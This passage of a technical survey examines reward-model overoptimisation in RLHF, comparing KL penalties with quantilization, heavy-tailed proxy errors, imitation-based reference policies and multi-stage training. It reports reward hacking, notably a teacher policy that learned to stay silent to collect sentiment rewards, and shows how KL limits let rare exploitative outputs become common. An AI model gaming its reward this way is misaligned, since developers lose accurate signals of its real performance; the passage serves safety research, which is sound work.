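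The location of the hump does not transfer reliably between models, so a safe distance for one model seems a poor guide to a safe distance for another. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved further under the same settings and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), by Çağatan and Akgün, reports that without a KL penalty, similar distances came with severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but not in models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain this odd pattern.

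### Does distance cause it?

A reward model has more chances to be wrong as the policy moves away from the reference policy, but the errors come from the reward model itself. Gao and colleagues had shown this by varying the size of the proxy reward model. At the same KL distance, optimising against a larger proxy did less harm.

They also considered what would happen if developers replaced the reward model with a freshly trained one during training. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, and each new reward model starts the curve again, the final gold score is

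k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The refreshes add b·d·log k to the score over the same distance. The team did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the stages' √KL distances add up. It is consistent with the results of Ziegler and colleagues, who got better summaries by collecting labels throughout training.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to update the reward model without new labels. When a reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, ordinary training minimises its error on the reference policy's responses. Its error on the current policy's responses may still be large, however many labels the developer collects from the reference policy. They therefore retrained the model on the same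 comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The ideal weight is the product of the two responses' density ratios.

They first showed this on a toy problem in which the policy chose points on a plane. The true reward rose and then fell with the original reward model, but training with the corrected one came close to the best possible policy in three rounds. The correction changed only the reward model, so the earlier decline can't have come from distance alone.

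Their language model results are harder to interpret, because the corrected method also replaced the reference policy in the penalty with a more recent version of the policy at each round. A larger reward model again judged the summaries in place of people. Averaged over three runs, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary PPO, and 73.6 per cent after three rounds of the corrected method. In a single-run comparison, updating the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised the figure from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. The full method reached 68.6 per cent with two rounds and 71.7 with three. Much of the improvement thus came from penalising movement away from a newer policy.

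The correction was also very mild, because the team raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. A comparison that the current policy is e⁵⁰ times less likely to produce than the reference policy would still count about 95 per cent as much as before. Such small differences in weight are unlikely to account for all of the remaining gain. The toy problem, which used the full weights, is better evidence that an inaccurate reward model causes the damage.

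### Does penalising distance prevent it?

Researchers cite the 2022 experiment for nearly opposite claims about the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite it when they say that the penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data, "preventing extreme overoptimization", while Rafailov and colleagues cite it when they say that the penalty alone has "proven inadequate to prevent reward hacking". Both descriptions are compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping. A strong enough penalty keeps a policy away from the worst results, but it doesn't improve the true reward at the KL distance where the policy stops.

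More recent comparisons mostly fit this picture. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of penalty coefficients with ordinary PPO, and the best one improved the gold score. But PPO with that coefficient still scored lower than their corrected method, both at its peak and at a given KL distance.

The case for the KL penalty looks stronger when the alternative is an entropy bonus, a restraint that has no reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the penalty with this bonus and trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three models overoptimised with the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved steadily, but it did about equally well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at every bonus strength they tried and never improved on its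 performance before reinforcement learning.

They attribute the difference to the KL penalty growing as a policy drifts, which pulls the policy back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable. When they reversed the bonus's sign to penalise entropy, the smallest model stopped overoptimising at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was still unstable or learned nothing. Tighter clipping in the PPO updates didn't fix that model's training either.

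This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who tested whether the penalty gives more true reward at a given distance. The newer experiment tested whether training stays stable over a whole run, and a penalty can help with that without improving the reward at a given distance. The newer evidence comes from single runs on one task, and Çağatan and Akgün call their explanation correlational. But it suggests that the pull towards a particular reference policy matters, since randomness alone was no substitute for it.

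A small KL distance can also have drawbacks. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length explained the change in its probability. Length explained more of the change when the KL constraint was tight, and more in smaller models. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. If so, tightening the constraint might reduce elaborate exploitation of the proxy but leave a simple bias towards length largely intact.

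### How much distance the data can support

The 2022 curves do not show how far a developer with a given number of human comparisons should let a policy move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but the curves' coefficients did not follow a clean pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) separates the number of comparisons from the distance the policy moves in a simple mathematical model.

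They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the responses suit any one prompt. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, and the policy may move at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

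σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same σ√(2·KL) as in the bell-curve example above. No policy can gain more than that from K nats, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The limit from M depends on how many responses the comparisons cover, which is at most 2M, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer has no information about any other response, so at most they can use the data to find the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and here N is about 2pM.

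Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise the limit. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries. If p were 0.01, the threshold would be 4.6 nats for style and 7.1 nats for summaries. These figures are illustrative, because p is a modelling device that developers cannot readily measure. It is more useful to know that ten times as many comparisons raise the threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

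The theorem explains why gains should level off, but not why they should turn into losses. The proof that policies can come close to the limit uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward, so optimising it further would never reduce the true reward on average. The true reward can decline on average only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allows, as real reward models evidently are.

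Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score under best-of-n. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so those results hardly distinguish the two. Curves in √M and M did much worse, at 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. For the two larger proxies, also with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M.

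The team produced these policies without reinforcement learning, either by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, or by reweighting the same 8,192 samples to approximate the penalised optimum. The best-of-n tests therefore reached a KL distance of only about 8 nats, and both methods could choose only among responses the reference policy had already produced.

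## Quantilization and what limited departure guarantees

Experiments on overoptimisation show how far particular policies could move before particular reward models became misleading. They provide no guarantee against an error that nobody has noticed. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on optimisation meant to withstand such errors. Like a KL penalty, her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution and restricts how far an agent can depart from it. But it caps the density ratio of every action, whereas a limit on KL divergence restricts only the average logarithm of that ratio.

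### An alternative to maximising

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Taylor was worried about agents that maximise a utility function which leaves out something people care about. For instance, an agent told to win money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. This utility function plays the same role as the proxy reward in RLHF.

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. For a language model, the natural choice is the reference policy ρ. If S is the set of top-scoring responses whose probabilities under ρ add up to q, the quantilizer's policy is

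π(y) = ρ(y)/q for responses in S, and 0 for all others.

When several responses tie at the boundary, they share the leftover probability in proportion to ρ. Setting q to 1 gives the reference policy, and shrinking q towards zero gives a maximiser. To approximate q = 0.01, a developer could draw 1,000 responses, rank them and choose one of the best ten at random.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option. A simple satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is a very reliable way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the trusted distribution hardly ever includes building one. In the same way, a quantilizer asked to cure cancer would be unlikely to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, even if its utility function scored that plan highly.

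### Why expected cost rises by at most 1/q

Suppose each response has a cost c(y), never negative, for the harm that the proxy ignores. Nobody has to know what these costs are. Write E_π[c] for the average cost under policy π. Because no response is more than 1/q times as probable under the quantilizer as under the reference policy,

E_π[c] = Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (ρ(y)/q) · c(y) = E_ρ[c] / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average cost at most ten times that of the reference policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The bound requires that costs not be negative, because multiplying a negative cost by 1/q makes it smaller, and the inequality could then fail. One suitable definition of cost is how much worse a response is than doing nothing, with any improvement counted as zero.

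A policy that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must also respect the cap. If it gave some response more than 1/q times its reference probability, the guarantee would fail when the cost was 1 for that response and 0 for all others. A quantilizer gets the most reward possible under the cap, because it gives the best responses as much probability as the cap allows until the probability runs out.

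Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) restates the result as a trade-off. A higher cap on the density ratio brings more utility but a weaker guarantee, and quantilizers offer the best available combinations of the two. The options range from pure imitation to maximisation, which has no useful guarantee.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Its density ratio, n·uⁿ⁻¹, never exceeds n, so its expected cost is at most n times that of the reference policy. (The cost of the chosen response can't exceed the total cost of all n draws.) But the quantilizer scores slightly higher under the same cap on the density ratio. With q = 0.01, its responses outscore 99.5 per cent of the reference policy's on average, compared with 99.0 per cent for best-of-100.

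### Choosing q

A hundredfold increase in harm is acceptable only if the harm was tiny to begin with. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen objects that the cost guarantee is a poor basis for choosing q, because we don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. He would choose q from evidence about how reliable the proxy is on ordinary behaviour.

The simplest version of this, which Gillen credits to Taylor, uses the proxy's average error. If the proxy overrates the reference policy's responses by k on average, treating the overestimate as the cost gives

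expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q.

In the rice example, the reward model overrates only the confident wrong answer, by 7 points. The reference policy gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, so k is 0.07.

| q | Confident and wrong | Expected proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 1% | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
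| 0.1 | 10% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 33% | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The guarantee is exact in every row because the only error is on the top-ranked response, which is the worst place for it. A developer who knew the proxy scores and k, but not which response was overrated, could pick q = 0.3 and get a true reward of 0.90. No β achieved more than 0.28. KL distance doesn't explain the difference. The 0.3-quantilizer is 1.20 nats from the reference policy, but a penalised optimum at 1.19 nats (β = 1.11) gives the wrong answer 39 per cent of the time and has a true reward of −0.47.

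The example is favourable to quantilization because the overrated answer is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave that answer 30 per cent of the time, the 0.3-quantilizer would always give it.

Measuring k is also hard when the worst errors are rare. If people check 10,000 responses from the reference policy and find none dangerous, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of its responses are dangerous. A 0.01-quantilizer might still produce a dangerous response up to about 3 per cent of the time.

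Gillen assumes more detailed information about the proxy's reliability. In his setting, the best policy isn't always a quantilizer and sometimes avoids the highest scores, where the proxy is too uncertain. He concedes that strong optimisation would require great certainty about human values, and that developers would be tempted to bypass a limit that made their systems less capable.

Random choice can help even without a trusted distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Its quantilising agent chooses at random among states where the observed reward passes a threshold. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and five of them have a true reward of zero, the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 95/100 = 0.855, while a maximiser might settle in one of the five. This works only if states with accurate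 rewards can also pass the threshold. The paper acknowledges that an agent that tampers with its reward signal may see much higher rewards than any of those states offer.

MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8, some pairs of actions can become 64 times as probable as before, whereas quantilizing the pair as a whole would limit the factor to 8. If a language model quantilized each of 24 tokens with q = 0.5, the factor could reach about 17 million. To avoid this, Gillen proposes building the safe distribution over whole plans and then sampling each step conditional on the earlier ones.

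### What a limit on KL divergence allows

A quantilizer's density ratio relative to the reference policy never exceeds 1/q, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most log(1/q). For q = 0.01, these limits are 100 and 4.6 nats. But a policy within 4.6 nats of the reference policy can have density ratios far above 100.

Take a disaster that the reference policy causes once in a million responses. A 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand. Now consider a policy that gives the disaster probability x and leaves the relative probabilities of everything else alone. With p for the disaster's original probability, its KL divergence is

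x · log(x/p) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

If the reference policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million, a new policy can cause it about 38 per cent of the time, a density ratio of about 380,000, and still satisfy a KL limit of 4.6 nats.

| Probability under the reference policy | Most a 0.01-quantilizer can give it | Most a policy within 4.6 nats can give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% |
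| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 18% |

If the disaster's original probability falls by a factor of a million, so does the quantilizer's risk. The risk under the KL limit only about halves, because it depends on the logarithm of that probability.

A forum post, *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, places the two restraints in one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

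D_α(π‖ρ) = log E_π[(π/ρ)^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, D_α becomes KL divergence, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Maximising score minus a multiple of D_α therefore gives the familiar KL-penalised optimum in the first case and a quantilizer in the second. Values of α in between give intermediate protection. For instance, a cap of 4.6 nats on D₂ would let the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster rise to about 1 per cent.

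The post uses Sudoku to show what the stricter cap gives up. Suppose an AI can solve the puzzles, but not in the way a person would. When it tries to imitate a person filling in a grid, it rarely produces a solution, so a quantilizer based on those imitations will rarely produce one either. A KL-penalised agent may well solve the puzzle, because the penalty leaves it free to reach rare good answers as well as rare disasters. But there is little assurance that it will solve the puzzle in a human-like way.

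### When the penalised optimum does have a cap

The 38 per cent policy satisfies a KL limit, but training with a KL penalty would arrive at it only if the proxy favoured the disaster strongly enough. The density ratio of the penalised optimum is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy and so can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β). Therefore

π*(y)/ρ(y) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

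If the proxy is bounded, the penalised optimum therefore has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, with this number in place of 1/q. In the rice example, where the scores span 5 points, the cap at β = 5 is 2.7 and the wrong answer's actual ratio is 2.5. At β = 1, the cap is 148 and the actual ratio is about 50.

The cap is useful only when β is large compared with the range of scores. If a reward model's scores span ten standard deviations, a cap of 100 requires a β of about 2.2. With the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the cap would be e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out.

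Rewards of 0 or 1 are a more favourable case. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n for image generators, points out that the penalised optimum then makes no image more than e^(1/β) times as probable as before. The optimum for such a reward is exactly a quantilizer. It raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor and lowers that of every failing response by the same factor, as a quantilizer does when it takes in every passing response and shares the leftover probability among the tied failures.

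For example, if 1 per cent of a model's answers pass a checker and β ≈ 0.217, then e^(1/β) is 100 and Z is 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. Each passing answer becomes 100/1.99 ≈ 50 times as probable, and the pass rate rises to about 50 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.0199 gives the same policy. If the checker wrongly passes a harmful answer, that answer also becomes about 50 times as probable.

The KL penalty therefore most resembles quantilization in training on verifiable rewards, where some methods, including DAPO, have removed it. However, these caps hold for the exact optimum, which trained networks only approach. A quantilizer that draws and ranks samples comes much closer to its theoretical policy because it involves no training.

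### The change-of-measure bound

Often a developer knows how far a policy has moved in nats but can't rely on a bounded proxy. There is still a limit on expected cost. For any policy π and any positive number λ,

E_π[c] ≤ (KL(π‖ρ) + log E_ρ[exp(λc)]) / λ.

Learning theorists use this change-of-measure inequality to prove PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how badly a randomised predictor can do on new data. The inequality follows from the formula for the penalised optimum. With λc as the reward and β set to 1, the highest possible value of E_π[λc] − KL(π‖ρ) is log E_ρ[exp(λc)], and rearranging gives the inequality.

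The inequality involves the average of exp(λc) under the reference policy, which weights large costs very heavily. A quantilizer's guarantee requires only that the ordinary average cost be small, while the KL bound requires severe costs to be so rare that they add little to the average even after exponentiation.

If the one-in-a-million disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then at 4.6 nats the bound is 0.38 with the best choice of λ, about 13.3. This matches the table, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

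If costs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best λ bounds the average cost at μ + σ√(2·KL). At 4.6 nats, the average cost can rise by at most about three standard deviations. This bound can be much tighter than the quantilizer's. With a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, it is about 13, while the quantilizer's bound of 100 times the mean is 1,000. Both bounds apply to a 0.01-quantilizer because its KL divergence is at most 4.6 nats.

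Now suppose every response costs at least 1 and the chance that the cost exceeds k is 1/k³ for k ≥ 1. The average cost is 1.5, so a 0.01-quantilizer's average cost is at most 150. But the average of exp(λc) is infinite for every positive λ, so the KL bound gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes how such heavy tails affect the KL penalty.

A commenter on Gillen's post observed that almost any sensible way of restraining a policy is the best response to some worst case, and gave the worst case for the KL penalty. Suppose an adversary chooses the proxy's error c, subject to the condition that β log E_ρ[exp(c/β)] is at most ε. By the change-of-measure bound with λ = 1/β, the expected true reward is at least

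E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖ρ) − ε.

Since ε is a constant, maximising this guarantee means maximising the ordinary RLHF objective. The KL penalty is therefore the best defence when developers know that the exponential average of the error is limited. This result parallels Taylor's theorem that quantilization is the best defence when they know only that the ordinary average is limited.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy. In the rice example, the wrong answer's error of 7 makes ε so large that the guarantee at every β is below the 0.27 the reference policy already earns. At β = 5 the guarantee is 0.24, although the true reward is 0.28. The commenter concluded that people should ask which worst case resembles their actual problem.

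*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the same identity, with the signs reversed, to protect against reward hacking in another way. An adversary lowers the reward of each response, subject to a KL penalty for departing from what the developer believes about that reward. If a response's reward is equally likely to be 5 or −2, its average is 1.5, but its worst-case value at a coefficient of 1 is −1.31. This method penalises responses whose reward is uncertain, while the usual KL penalty applies to any response that becomes more probable, however certain its reward. The paper treats the two coefficients as having distinct roles, but ties them together for simplicity.

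### Who connected the penalty with quantilization

Taylor wrote about quantilizers as a defence against Goodhart effects more than three years before Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty to RLHF. *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts, dates her post on the cost constraint to September 2015 and another, with "avoiding Goodhart's Law" in its title, to January 2016.

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* seems to be the earliest work to connect the two restraints explicitly. Judging by the order of posts on the forum, it probably appeared between 2016 and 2018, before the KL penalty was used in RLHF. It mainly discusses how the two differ. It recommends neither as a complete solution, and it warns that an agent with a KL penalty may give some actions much higher probability than the trusted distribution does.

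The connection between the KL penalty and distrust of the reward developed separately, first in work by Jaques and colleagues and then in work by Ziegler and colleagues. By 2022, people discussing AI safety were making the argument more generally. Gao and colleagues studied both Goodhart effects and the KL penalty that year, but they cited Taylor only among general remedies and did not identify her proposal with the penalty.

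Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation also appeared as a forum post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. One commenter doubted that people would ever give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth, and argued that if they can't, staying close to existing data is an important way to avoid "Goodharting on bad feedback". The commenter was treating the penalty as a safety measure, but didn't mention quantilizers.

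Gillen's January 2023 post gives the clearest comparison with a known date. He writes that fine-tuned generative models "act a lot like soft optimizers", his term for systems that limit how hard they pursue a goal. He credits Linda Linsefors, Sam Marks, Charlie Steiner and a writer called tailcalled with similar remarks.

Gillen's more specific claim is that a quantilizer, like the penalised optimum, can be described as a Bayesian update, but on different evidence. With the KL penalty, a response's chance of passing Korbak and colleagues' imaginary test rises smoothly with its reward, whereas with a quantilizer every response above a threshold passes and every response below it fails. Developers could therefore train a quantilizer with the same kind of objective, but a failed test would carry an infinite penalty, so he suggests replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth approximation. He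 is proposing a change to the reward used in training, which is a weaker claim than the later one that the field had already adopted quantilization by accident.

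## When the protection fails: heavy tails, untrusted references and repeated stages

The KL penalty protects against a flawed reward only if three assumptions hold. Large errors in the proxy reward must be so rare that a policy can't exploit them without incurring a large KL penalty. The reference policy must behave acceptably, and it must stay the same throughout training. Any of these assumptions can fail even when training optimises the penalised reward perfectly.

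### Heavy-tailed errors

A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, no limit on KL divergence, however small, caps the average proxy reward. For any target reward, some policy within the KL limit has a higher average.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t for some constant c, and leaving everything else in proportion. Those responses each score more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. If their original total probability was p, the KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t) · log(1/p). Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

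Suppose every proxy reward is at least 1 and the chance of exceeding t is 1/t². One response in a trillion then scores above a million. Raising the probability of such responses to 0.1 per cent costs

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats.

This adds at least 1,000 to the average proxy reward. The actual gain is about 2,000, because responses above a million average two million in this distribution. Higher thresholds give the same gain for less:

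| Threshold | Original probability | New probability | Added proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 2,000 | 0.00003 |

A larger β doesn't help. Even at β = 1,000, the change in the middle row incurs a penalty of 20 but raises the reward by 2,000. The penalised reward has no maximum at any β, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite.

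The same trick fails under an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ. Raising the average by 1 this way requires a KL divergence of 0.94 nats at a threshold of 100 and 0.99 nats at a threshold of 1,000, so going further into the tail does not reduce the divergence.

The word "catastrophic" is slightly misleading for this result. A policy 0.02 nats from the reference policy is almost the same policy. If true rewards follow a bell curve, their average can move by at most 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The developer sees an enormous proxy reward but has a model about as useful as the original. The result would be disastrous only if the harm were heavy-tailed too, for example if those rare responses did damage in proportion to their scores.

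Training might not find these policies. According to the paper, it is more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, possibly along with the true reward. Its greater concern is the practice of holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy then has a fixed number of nats to divide between writing better responses and producing extreme scores. Once the extreme scores are large enough, giving up quality barely lowers the proxy reward.

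### When light tails are enough

The paper also has a positive theorem. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, the penalised optimum's expected true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. (The theorem's statement omits independence, but the discussion lists it as a requirement.)

The formula for the optimum helps explain this. It multiplies each response's probability by

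exp((true reward + error)/β) = exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β).

If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor weights good and bad responses equally. The policy therefore achieves the same true reward as it would with an exact reward model at the same β, and the error's only harm is some extra KL divergence.

Independence is a strong assumption. It fails in the rice example, where the reward model is wrong only about the worst answer. In the paper's subtler example, true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it adds unbiased, light-tailed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Even so, a proxy score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore stops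 improving the true reward. The paper gives the limit of the true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of the noisy range need the least noise to reach a high score.

### The tails of real reward models

To find out which theorem applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like bell curves. One plot of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous, but random strings are a poor substitute for a reference policy's responses.

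A sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about responses that occur once in a trillion, so the team also searched directly for high-scoring strings, using a method developed for attacking chatbots' safety training. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model and would gain less than 0.03 in reward. If the scores follow a bell curve, as they appear to, the same divergence could raise the reward by about five standard deviations.

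This is fairly good evidence that a policy could not have exploited Starling through extreme scores with only a small KL divergence, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A model that scores texts of limited length can't strictly have heavy-tailed scores, because there are finitely many texts and therefore a highest score. In practice, what matters is whether scores behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach.

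But light tails don't explain why policies still overoptimise. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell in experiments with ordinary reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors in those models depended on the true reward, in which case its positive theorem wouldn't apply. It concludes that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far.

Future rewards may also have heavier tails, as profits from stock trading do. A developer could cap the reward, but a trading agent would then have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

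Theorists are still working on heavy-tailed rewards. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalised learning with an imperfect model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with higher-order Rényi divergence. It proves that limiting this divergence also limits the expected reward when the chance of a reward exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail.

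The table above illustrates why a higher order helps, although it uses an even heavier tail than those Zhang and colleagues study. As the threshold rises, KL divergence falls from 1.5 nats to almost nothing, but Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at 13.8 nats. Zhang and colleagues report that higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than the KL penalty did, both in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and in experiments with attacks on the reward model.

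### A reference policy that imitates people

The penalty offers little protection if the reference policy itself does harm, so developers might use one that imitates people they trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitation is much less safe than the people it imitates. Training brings the imitator's behaviour close to the people's, and the penalty keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the imitator's, but the new policy's behaviour may still not be close to the people's.

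Suppose people never take some harmful action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 1 per cent of the time. The divergence of the people from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the model has no KL penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite. A policy could take the harmful action every time with a divergence of 4.6 nats from the model.

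Better imitation would not necessarily solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave, gives more weight to theories that can be written as shorter programs, and updates on what it observes. One of those programs imitates people perfectly until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the proxy reward. Until then, it predicts the data exactly as well as a program that always imitates people, so the imitator gives it less weight only because it is longer.

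If the extra instructions take 100 bits, this program has about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of faithful imitation. A policy can therefore switch to it with a total KL divergence of about 69 nats, however long it goes on acting. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a single 24-token continuation, so seven continuations at that rate would total 70 nats.

More data hardly helps, because the policy needs only one simple event that the data doesn't include. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

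The theorem shows that such policies exist within a modest KL limit. Concluding that they are dangerous requires the further assumption that a policy must behave badly to earn near-maximal proxy reward. The ideal imitator cannot be built, so the team looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

### The silent teacher

In one experiment, a policy was trained to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. After each reply from the student, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

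An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. A small β stopped mattering once the policy found a high-reward strategy, while a large one prevented the policy from learning anything. The team instead built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the network.

When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns used few tokens, the teacher could collect many such rewards before the conversation ended. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so the policy could continue it with little additional divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy but couldn't fully sustain it.

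GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the resulting transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent. When conversations were longer but the total KL limit was unchanged, empty turns were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a low divergence per token doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from human behaviour despite being within 10 nats of the imitator. But they didn't measure this, and Mixtral may have learned the pattern from blank or badly formatted transcripts. The experiment also used only a few training runs, and the team discarded one 10-nat policy because it earned too little reward. The experiment does clearly show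 that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to start a simple pattern, then continue it with little further penalty because the reference policy would continue it too.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the demonstrator assigns to it. If one theory gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.4, and requests help from a person the remaining 10 per cent of the time. If the plausible theories include the true one, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator.

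Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model, so the team could not test it. They also acknowledge that keeping a policy this close to human behaviour may mean losing some of what superhuman intelligence could achieve.

### When each stage resets the reference policy

Developers may train a model in several stages and use the result of each stage as the reference policy for the next. The density ratios then multiply, as they do when an agent quantilizes several decisions separately:

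π₃/ρ = (π₃/π₂) · (π₂/π₁) · (π₁/ρ).

If each stage can make a response at most 100 times as probable, three stages can make it a million times as probable. A disastrous response that originally had a one-in-a-million chance could then become certain without exceeding the cap at any stage.

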